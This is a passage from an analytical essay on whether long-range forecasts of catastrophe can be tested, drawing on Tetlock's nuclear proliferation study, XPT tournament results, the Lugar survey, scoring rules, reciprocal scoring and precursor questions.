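| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% that proved wrong | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

The nuclear specialists did much better than the others. They gave fewer false alarms and missed fewer of the countries that went nuclear, so their advantage didn't come simply from predicting proliferation more or less often. The border specialists had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest the difference arises because the engineering needed to build a bomb follows well-understood principles, while political science has no equally firm principles about secessions and border wars.

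Errors grew with the horizon. The nuclear specialists' Brier score rose from 0.02 over five years to 0.05 over 25, and for borders the error grew two and a half times as fast. But more can happen over a longer period, which makes every method's score worse. Someone who always predicted no change in nuclear status would have scored about 0.02 over five years and 0.12 over 25. The specialists barely beat this rule, if at all, over five years, but had less than half its error over 25. Their lead over the other forecasters also grew, from about 0.01 over five years to roughly 0.03 over the longer periods.

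Even on questions about borders, where expertise didn't help, both groups scored about 0.15 over 25 years. This was better than the 0.23 they would have scored by predicting no change, or the 0.17 by giving every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Some people could therefore forecast some political events 25 years ahead better than simple rules did.

The forecasters adjusted less well for time. If the hazard is constant, a 20% chance within five years implies a 67% chance within 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their figures too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to adjusting correctly. Forecasters may make the same mistake when estimating the chance of catastrophe within ten or twenty years if they start from a feeling about the next few years.

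### A favourable choice of subject

Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They wanted variables that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years and whose causes people partly understand. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and often leaves visible traces. The researchers think a forecaster could do well by asking four questions: whether a country has such a programme, whether it fears for its existence, whether allies or treaties could reassure it, and whether outside pressure could stop it. One participant reasoned in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later.

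The specialists kept their lead when the researchers looked only at the three countries that became nuclear powers, and also when they added Iran and other states that had caused concern in 1997. This suggests that the lead did not come only from ruling out easy cases such as Brazil and Sweden.

The small number of events is a harder objection to answer. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as separate cases, but all the successes come from three countries. North Korea's nuclear test, for example, counts in the 25-year forecasts from 1988 and in the 10-year and 25-year forecasts from 1997. If a few governments had decided differently, the specialists might have lost their lead. The researchers concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

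The answer scale is another limitation. Participants could answer only in multiples of 10%, and had to write 0 for anything below 5%. As a result, 65% of all answers were 0. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance over ten years, a distinction that most estimates of extinction require.

Forecasters in 1997 also knew how about eight countries had built nuclear weapons, whereas forecasters of existential catastrophe have no earlier case from which to learn the warning signs.

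### The one question about nuclear war

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the other forecasters. Nobody used one, so the specialists earned better scores.

Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the answers as if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. The specialists' Brier score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts together would then be 0.85 and the others' 0.73, which reverses the ranking. The real scores therefore depend on a single outcome and are weak evidence of who understood the risk better. The researchers point out that nobody will ever know whether the yearly chance of nuclear war in that period was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war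 for the 25 years.

The specialists had a good record on proliferation, but their forecasts for the more distant future hardly differed from the other group's. They put the chance of nuclear use at 29% within fifty years and 40% within a hundred, while the others put it at 30% and 42%. The specialists' record therefore doesn't help in choosing between a high and a low estimate.

### The first 38 XPT questions

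The XPT's resolved questions cover less than three years, but the people who answered them also gave probabilities of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the first results, for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate in the tournament. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change method, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

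Simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's nuclear specialists were also little or no more accurate than a forecast of "no change" at five years, and beat it only later. The success of simple methods on these questions is a poor reason to use them for existential catastrophe. A rule that always predicts no change gives human extinction a probability of zero, and if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to record the error.

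The biggest surprises concerned AI. The table lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
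| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, in July 2025. On all four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

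Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

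In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were closer to the truth only on AI. This pattern may explain part of the overall tie. It also makes it risky to conclude from the AI results that specialists are generally better judges of new technology, or from the climate results that they exaggerate.

The AI results also do not directly support the experts' higher estimates of extinction. These results concern how fast AI improves, and the superforecasters remained less worried than the experts even when both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. Faster progress should matter more for the superforecasters' ten-year estimates, which depended heavily on when AGI would arrive.

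### Did the better forecasters fear catastrophe more?

The XPT's organisers hoped that short-range accuracy would help decide whose long-range estimates to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. So far, the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk are all close to zero, and none is statistically significant.

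The sample is large enough to rule out a strong correlation between participants' scores and their estimates of the probability of extinction through AI by 2100. With the 163 people who gave an estimate, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.15 or below −0.15, so a real correlation of 0.5 would almost certainly have shown up. Neither sceptics nor worried people can therefore claim that skilled forecasters, as measured by these questions, tend to share their view.

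There could still be a weaker link between lasting skill and estimated risk. A score on 38 questions measures skill imperfectly, because luck matters and several questions depend on the same development. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a group of this size. The participants were also selected for expertise or forecasting ability, and a link is harder to find among people with similar skills.

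Even a clear correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk would have been hard to interpret. Someone who generally expects things to stay as they are will score well on questions about unlikely events in a quiet period, and will probably also give a low probability of extinction. They would look like a skilled forecaster, but the same expectation would have produced both the good score and the low estimate.

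The public sample differed in accuracy from the tournament participants much more than the participants differed from one another. Although its members were educated, they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. They also thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 more likely than the nuclear experts and the superforecasters did, so the least accurate group was, as a group, the most worried about nuclear war. But the public's median for extinction through AI by 2030 lay between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts, so the pattern doesn't hold for every risk. The public's low accuracy is a reason to give its estimates less weight, but it doesn't help in choosing between the superforecasters and the experts.

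### The Lugar survey

Some older forecasts were about catastrophes themselves. In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in nuclear proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) gives their probabilities for four kinds of attack anywhere in the world. The last row refers to a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

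| Attack | Median, five years | Median, ten years | Average, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological terrorism with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical terrorism with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

The ten years ended in 2015. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened in the almost two decades since the survey. The nerve gas attacks in Syria's civil war don't count, because the chemical question covered only terrorists and Western governments blamed those attacks on the Syrian state.

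Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor and argue that most of them should have given answers below 10%, which is too harsh for any one kind of attack. If the chance of a nuclear attack was 20%, there was an 80% chance that the decade would pass without one. The absence of an attack refutes only the four people who had answered 100%. In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues combine the answers with the years without an attack since the survey, and the average for a nuclear attack within ten years falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%. A 10% forecast can also be valid without an attack, which the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) overlooked when it remarked, with the five-year period almost over, that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the estimates to be valid.

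The four kinds of attack together are a somewhat better test. Lugar put the combined chance of at least one within ten years at up to 70%. At 70%, the chance of none was 30%, so a decade without an attack was mildly surprising and is some evidence that the survey overstated the risk. If the same risk had continued for a second decade, the chance of twenty years without an attack would have been only 9%, but the respondents gave no estimates of attacks for that period.

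Another question in the survey, about how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, provides a better test. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea has tested its first weapon since then, and it may already have had one when the survey began. The five-year forecast was therefore off by one or two countries, and the twenty-year forecast by five or six. Only three of the 63 people who answered for twenty years expected fewer than two new nuclear powers. Luck can't easily explain the experts' error, although there is only one history to compare with their answers.

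Tetlock's forecasters also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though the specialists did so less than the others. Lugar's respondents answered soon after the discovery of Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's black-market network, which may have made further proliferation seem more likely. Such warnings may also have helped prevent the proliferation they described. Nearly four fifths of the respondents thought their governments were spending too little to prevent proliferation, and Lugar published the results to encourage more action. If governments acted on such fears, the danger in 2005 may have been greater than one can infer from the outcome.

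The survey also had weaknesses unrelated to the outcome. Lugar chose experts whose opinions he valued and said he did not intend the survey as a scientific poll. Far more answers about attacks fell between 50% and 59% than just below or just above that range. Booker and colleagues think many respondents wrote 50%, which people often do when they have no idea. Later writers also misreported the estimates. A catalogue of citations by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) includes a 2005 paper that presents the 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question was about an attack anywhere.

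### Forecasts of a great-power war

Another survey of national security experts gave a median probability of 5% that a nuclear conflict between great powers would kill at least 80 million people within twenty years. That death toll is about 1% of humanity, a tenth of the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe. A commenter in the forum discussion *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* reported the result but warned that some of the survey's figures look wrong, because the average is less than half the median. Averages of risk estimates are usually higher than medians, since a few people give very large answers.

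The twenty years are not over. If they pass without such a war, that will be little evidence of which forecasts were better, because someone who put the risk at 5% gave a 95% chance of no war, and someone who put it at 0.5% gave a 99.5% chance.

The same commenter mentioned a forecast whose period has ended. Superforecasters working for the company Good Judgment had given a 2% chance that a state would kill at least one person with a nuclear weapon before 2021. If such an attack happened, they gave an 84% chance that it would involve fewer than ten explosions. No state attacked, which is only weak evidence that the 2% estimate was sound, and nobody could check the 84% estimate at all. Estimating the risk of extinction from nuclear war requires estimates of how a disaster would develop once it had begun, but the record almost never includes a test of such estimates.

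### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026, AI systems rivalled strong human forecasters on short-range questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced an ongoing test that automatically generates questions and scores the systems' answers once the outcomes are known. Because the questions are about future events, the answers can't be in the text a system learned from.

Language models have no such record over ten or twenty years. The test is only two years old, and models that can answer a wide range of forecasting questions are not much older, so their first ten-year forecasts won't resolve until the 2030s. Tetlock's questions from 1997 can't fairly test a current system, because its training data includes outcomes such as North Korea's bomb and South Sudan's independence. A system trained only on texts from before 1997 could be tested fairly, but it would have far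 less training data and might forecast worse for that reason alone.

AI systems can answer thousands of questions quickly, which should make it easier to measure their calibration on ordinary events. But producing more forecasts does not increase the number of past catastrophes to test them against. It is also unclear whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones any better for AI systems than for people. The XPT participants have made both kinds of forecast, so their answers can provide some evidence of whether the skill carries over in humans.

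### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the participants answered. Some return to subjects from the first 38, such as the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. Others concern global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, American spending on computer research, and the share of people in rich countries who have or seek work. The results will show whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, which is close to the ten-year horizon.

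The most informative AI question may be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1 and be a serious failure for the superforecasters' view of AI timing. If he doesn't, the disagreement would remain almost unchanged, because the result would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

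A few questions concern events closer to catastrophe. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so the outcome will test their forecasts of serious but survivable disasters. The superforecasters' estimate of a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people can also be checked. If no such attack happens, another quiet period will provide only weak evidence about which forecasters are better.

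The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether the people who did best on the 2030 questions hold different views about long-term existential risk. Eight-year accuracy is more relevant here than three-year accuracy, but the questions won't all be independent tests, because AI could again cause several surprises at once. Many participants have probably changed their minds about AI since the 2022 tournament, and the scores will be based on what they believed then.

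## Can estimates of so rare an event be calibrated or scored?

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happens is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Researchers often take a result seriously only if luck would produce it less than one time in twenty, so a critic who thinks the 1% is too high needs about 300 resolved cases, with no event having happened, to show it. Only 38 of the XPT's questions have resolved so far.

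The number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the stated probability.

| Stated probability | Cases without a single occurrence that the critic needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

These figures are for the easiest case, in which the events practically never happen. If the true chance is 0.5% and the forecaster says 1%, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 300 events happens, and the 1% will then look reasonable. A researcher needs about 2,000 cases to tell 1% from 0.5% fairly reliably.

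An estimate that is much too low is easier to expose, provided someone survives the event. If a forecaster gives each of 300 events a 0.01% chance and one of them happens, the chance of even one happening was only 3% by those estimates.

Asking more people doesn't help test calibration, because 169 forecasts of the same event can be checked against only one outcome. The events also have to be independent, but several of the XPT's questions about AI depended on the same unexpected progress. Someone who wanted to test their calibration on ten-year forecasts would have to write down 300 unrelated forecasts now and wait until 2036.

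### What a quiet decade can teach

For extinction there is only one case per decade, and survival is the only outcome that anyone can observe. Imagine two forecasters, one who gives extinction a 10% chance per decade and one who gives it 0.01%. We trust them equally at first, meaning that we think each is as likely as the other to have the right figure. A decade then passes without extinction. The first forecaster gave this a 90% chance and the second 99.99%, so our trust in the first falls to

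$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.9999}\approx 47\%,$$

and our trust in the second rises to 53%. At this rate it takes 285 years of survival before we favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

The next table repeats the calculation for other high estimates, always against a rival who says 0.01% per decade.

| Higher estimate, per decade | Trust in it after one quiet decade | Quiet years until the odds are 20 to 1 against it |
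|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% | about 3,000 |
| 10% | 47% | 285 |
| 50% | 33% | 43 |
| 99% | 1% | 7 |

Survival can therefore refute someone who is nearly certain of doom within ten years, but it barely helps us choose between estimates in the range that most experts give. The XPT's AI experts put the probability of extinction through AI by 2030 at 0.02%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. If humanity is still here in 2030, someone who had trusted both groups equally should give the experts 49.995% of their trust and the superforecasters 50.005%. Even this small shift assumes that survival counts as evidence, which Thomas accepts and the defenders of the anthropic shadow dispute.

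### Scoring rules at small probabilities

For events that people do survive, the choice of scoring rule decides how much a mistake about a small probability costs. The logarithmic score, the main alternative to the Brier score, charges $-\ln p$ if an event with forecast $p$ happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe, which makes the rules "proper". If the true chance is $q$, the average extra loss from stating $p$ instead is

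$$(q-p)^2 \quad\text{for the Brier score, and}\quad q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\quad\text{for the logarithmic score.}$$

The table gives this loss for an event whose true chance is 1%.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

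If the true chance of catastrophe is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.01% loses about 0.0001 on average under the Brier score, the same as one who says 51% when the true chance is 50%. The logarithmic score penalises the first error about 180 times as heavily as the second. If an organiser pays $1,000 per point, someone who writes 0.01% without thinking, when research would have led them to 1%, loses 10 cents on average under the Brier score and $36 under the logarithmic one. The Brier score therefore gives forecasters little financial reason to spend hours on research.

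*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger and colleagues, recommends logarithmic scoring for this reason and for its treatment of certainty. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to an event that then happens can recover under the Brier score, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Seven XPT participants gave a 0 for extinction through AI. On a question with an observable outcome, a single forecast like that could cancel out a forecaster's good scores on every other question, so an organiser would probably have to cap the loss or forbid zeros.

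Even a better scoring rule needs many cases. If the true chance is 1%, then each time the event doesn't happen, a careless forecaster who says 0.01% gets a slightly better logarithmic score than one who correctly says 1%. In the one case in a hundred where it does happen, the careless forecaster scores much worse. The chance that no event has happened yet, leaving the careless forecaster ahead, is 68% after 38 such questions and 5% after 300.

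Some people would penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates could do more harm. Karger and colleagues reject this because they expect such a rule to confuse forecasters and damage the credibility of the exercise. They would give policymakers unbiased forecasts and let them weigh the two kinds of error. If a government ignores any risk below 1%, they would rather educate the government than inflate the number. That seems right, since a reader who knows that the rule rewards exaggeration can't tell how much to subtract.

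### When nobody can collect

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score forecasts or collect a prize. Forecasters can therefore be paid only if extinction doesn't happen, and the forecast that scores best in that case is 0%. Even a proper scoring rule then rewards them for answering 0%, whatever they believe. Reputation creates the same incentive. Astral Codex Ten reports readers' suspicion that this biases superforecasters' estimates downwards, and asks whether experts might instead be unconsciously seeking prestige. The XPT's organisers tried to get around the problem by paying mainly for other things, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of smaller disasters.

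Bets that the sceptic pays in advance, described earlier, avoid the problem in principle, but interest makes most of them unattractive. Suppose a safe ten-year investment earns 4% a year. A sceptic who pays $100 today will want at least $148 back in ten years, because the investment would have returned that much. A worried person who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction by then could promise up to $164, because they see only a 90% chance of having to repay it. That leaves $16 to bargain over. If they put the chance at 1%, it leaves only about $1.50.

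The sceptic also has to wait ten years for the money, and a 10% chance that the other person won't pay offsets the whole $16. The worried person could put the $100 aside as security, but then they couldn't spend it before the world ends, which was the reason for taking it. A worried person with good credit doesn't need the sceptic anyway, because they could borrow from a bank at 4%, and extinction would cancel that loan too. The people most likely to accept worse terms are those banks won't lend to, and the sceptic has the same reasons to refuse them.

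A long-term loan can be repaid only if people survive, so interest rates might reflect how likely lenders and borrowers think survival is. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). In simple economic models, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the real rate. If everyone expected a 10% risk per decade, the real rate would be about 1 point higher. A 1% risk would add about 0.1 points, and a 0.01% risk about 0.001 points.

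Long-term interest rates often move by several hundredths of a percentage point in a day, so the effect of smaller risks would be undetectable. A rise of a full percentage point would be visible but ambiguous, since people who expect AI to make them much richer also save less. Fear of a disaster they expect to survive has the opposite effect, because it gives them a reason to save more. And if most investors have never thought about extinction, market rates won't reflect an informed estimate of its probability. Traders who know better usually grow rich by correcting such mistakes, but in this case they could only borrow and spend early, up to the limit of their credit.

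### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unobservable outcome with one that can be observed within days. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. The answers are more informative than those of an ordinary popularity poll because each team knows that the other consists of careful people. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea with Schelling points, which are answers that people settle on when they can't communicate. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to choose.

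Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can agree without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues, who proposed the method, imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if all three choose it, so they might all be lazy. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that their own would give the same answer as hers, they have to do it too to win.

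A small model shows both why the method can work and how it can fail. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight $\alpha$ and about the prize for matching others with weight $\pi$. The forecast that suits them best is a weighted average,

$$f=\frac{\alpha\times(\text{own best estimate})+\pi\times(\text{expected answer of the others})}{\alpha+\pi}.$$

If a person has no reason to think the others are biased, their own estimate is their best guess at the others' answer, and they report it honestly. But suppose someone believes the risk is 5%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. They will report 2%, and a larger prize would bring their answer closer to 1%.

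Karger and colleagues discuss this danger and rely on the forecasters' good records to prevent it, since a person who trusts the other team has no reason to expect a bias. That assumption is reasonable for questions like those on which the forecasters earned their records, but less so for extinction, where many participants think that whole groups of their colleagues are wrong. Someone might also leave out a fact that the other team is unlikely to know, but large teams reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Organisers can make collusion harder by keeping the teams anonymous.

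To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited online participants in June 2021 and analysed answers from 1,284 of them. The ten questions concerned Covid-19, the weather, share prices and oil prices, and all resolved within four weeks. The researchers offered prizes to one group for accuracy under Brier scoring, and to a second group for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows accuracy in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower numbers are better.

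| Group | Median error, single best estimate | Median error, whole range of estimates | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as Brier scoring on single estimates. It did slightly worse, by a statistically significant margin, on the whole range, which included each person's estimates of unlikely high and low values. This is a small reason for caution about using it for existential risk, where the unlikely values matter most.

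The more serious limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, so the participants were predicting people who were trying to predict reality. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that this is closer to scoring people against an independent estimate of the truth than to reciprocal scoring itself. For questions about 2050 or 2100, no one can yet score either side's answers against real outcomes. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams largely agreed, but no one can observe what would have happened under policies that the country didn't adopt. Karger and colleagues concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that two teams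 may agree because they share a misconception.

### Why did the better predictors give lower risks?

XPT participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's forecasts, so they could hold an unusual opinion and still score well if they knew it was unusual. Those who predicted others best gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) compares the best and worst fifths of these predictors on the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth gave 0.4% and the worst 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

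Hadshar lists medians for extinction through AI, which include the shorter horizons.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Best-predicting fifth of superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Best-predicting fifth of AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

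The best-predicting experts, of whom there were only five, put the risk by 2030 at about a seventieth of the figure for all AI experts. Selecting good predictors doesn't consistently bring the estimates of experts and superforecasters closer together. For 2050, the best experts' figure is 40 times the best superforecasters', about the same ratio as for the full groups.

Clancy, who studies science policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes the pattern as a reason to prefer the lower estimates. People who can predict what others will say plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. If they understand the case for high risk and still reject it, their rejection should count for more than that of someone who doesn't understand it.

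Hadshar mentions a less flattering explanation. Superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and the superforecasters came out ahead because they were better at predicting one another's. They are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may know what the others think without knowing whether it is right.

This explains the superforecasters' lead over the experts better than it explains the differences within each group. Those differences could arise because people tend to assume that others think much as they do, and the participants most worried about AI did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6%. If people expect everyone to share their own estimate, someone who believes 0.1% misses that median by about 6 percentage points, while someone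 who believes 32% misses it by 26. When errors are scored in percentage points, people with high estimates will therefore tend to score worse, even if their estimates are correct. Scoring the ratio between the guess and the median instead would penalize very low estimates more.

The resolved XPT questions provide a partial check. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions. If this general accuracy explained their low estimates of risk, we would expect the most accurate participants to give low estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such link, which makes it somewhat more likely that the low estimates of people with good reciprocal scores are tied to something specific to predicting other people.

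### Practising on other events

Since nobody can be calibrated on extinction, researchers have to test and train people on other questions. In calibration training, people answer many questions and then see how often they were right when they claimed to be 60% or 90% sure. They may also learn to start from base rates and to avoid common errors in reasoning. In tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence agencies in the early 2010s, less than an hour of training in these methods improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

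That is a good improvement for an hour's training, but it was measured on ordinary political and economic questions. For a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.2, a 10% improvement is 0.02, which is about 200 times the improvement from forecasting 0.01% instead of 1% for an event that doesn't happen. A trainee could gain the full 10% without learning anything about very small probabilities. Karger and colleagues therefore suggest practice in simulated worlds, where people could make forecasts below 1% and learn to recognise systems that can suddenly run out of control. They admit that a century of research has found it hard to transfer skills from one subject to another.

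Researchers can test estimates more directly when the rare events do sometimes happen, especially if they add up many small probabilities. Clancy does this with a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The lower ends of their ranges add up to 1.23 expected attacks, the midpoints to 2.75 and the upper ends to 5.4. There was apparently one attack in that period.

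If the groups act independently, the chance of seeing at most one attack is about 65% on the lower estimates, 24% on the midpoints and 3% on the upper ones. The record is therefore evidence against the upper estimates, but it does little to distinguish the lower estimates from the midpoints. It also concerns whether groups attack at all, and most such attacks would kill few people. Clancy says the record isn't a lot to go on.

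Forecasts of natural disasters offer another check, because a person's opinion of AI should hardly affect their opinion of asteroids and volcanoes. Clancy reports that the third of XPT participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that natural causes would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. These estimates differ by a factor of 14, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of 3.7 or more. Clancy suspects that the worried group is wrong, because pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe and because superforecasters who are too optimistic learn this from their scores. The second reason is weaker for such small probabilities, because no one has received enough feedback to learn whether their 0.01% should have been 0.14%.

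### Forecasting the precursors

A precursor is an earlier and more likely event that would change the estimated probability of the catastrophe. Karger and colleagues arrange precursors in trees and illustrate the method with invented numbers. In their example, AI has a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. The chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2045 is 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it doesn't. If AI reaches the score, the chance of an existential catastrophe through AI by 2070 is 20% with such growth and 8% without it. If AI doesn't reach the score, the two figures are 5% and 1%. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding the results gives an initial estimate of 7.4%. By 2030 the forecaster would move to 13.4% or 1.4%, depending on AI's score, decades before the main question resolves.

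The same method works for a ten-year estimate with a two-year precursor. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that an engineered disease causes an existential catastrophe by the end of 2036. The worried forecaster says 1% and the sceptic says 0.01%. As a precursor, they choose a deliberate release of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1,000 people by the end of 2028. The worried forecaster gives this a 10% chance and would raise the main estimate to 5.5% if it happened. The sceptic gives it a 1% chance and would raise the main estimate to 0.5%.

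Each forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities. This fixes what they must say if no such release happens. For the worried forecaster it is

$$\frac{1\%-0.1\times 5.5\%}{0.9}=0.5\%.$$

| | Now | If the precursor happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster's estimate | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Sceptic's estimate | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
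| Trust in the worried forecaster | 50% | 91% | 48% |
| Estimate of someone who weighs both by trust | 0.5% | 5% | 0.24% |

If the attack happens, it favours the worried forecaster by 10 to 1, because they gave it ten times the probability the sceptic did. It would take about 2,300 years of survival to favour the sceptic as strongly. If the attack doesn't happen, trust shifts only a little towards the sceptic, as it did after the quiet decade, but this takes two years instead of ten.

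Choosing a good precursor is difficult because the most alarming ones are usually the least likely. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise fears of a nuclear catastrophe but is extremely unlikely. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would change the estimate very little. The XPT included a similarly alarming but unlikely precursor, an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2030. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.25% and experts at 1.22%. If such a pandemic occurred, someone who had trusted both groups equally should then favour the experts by about 5 to 1. If it did not, as both groups expect, that person's trust should shift toward the superforecasters by only a quarter of a percentage point.

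Karger and colleagues propose a measure for comparing precursors before they resolve. It divides how much a precursor would change the average estimate by how much forecasters would still disagree if they assumed the same answer. A question about who will win the baseball World Series scores close to zero. The measure doesn't account for how likely the precursor is, so a forecaster has to consider that separately. It also depends on the forecasters' opinions, so if they all misjudge what a precursor would mean, a useless question can get a high score.

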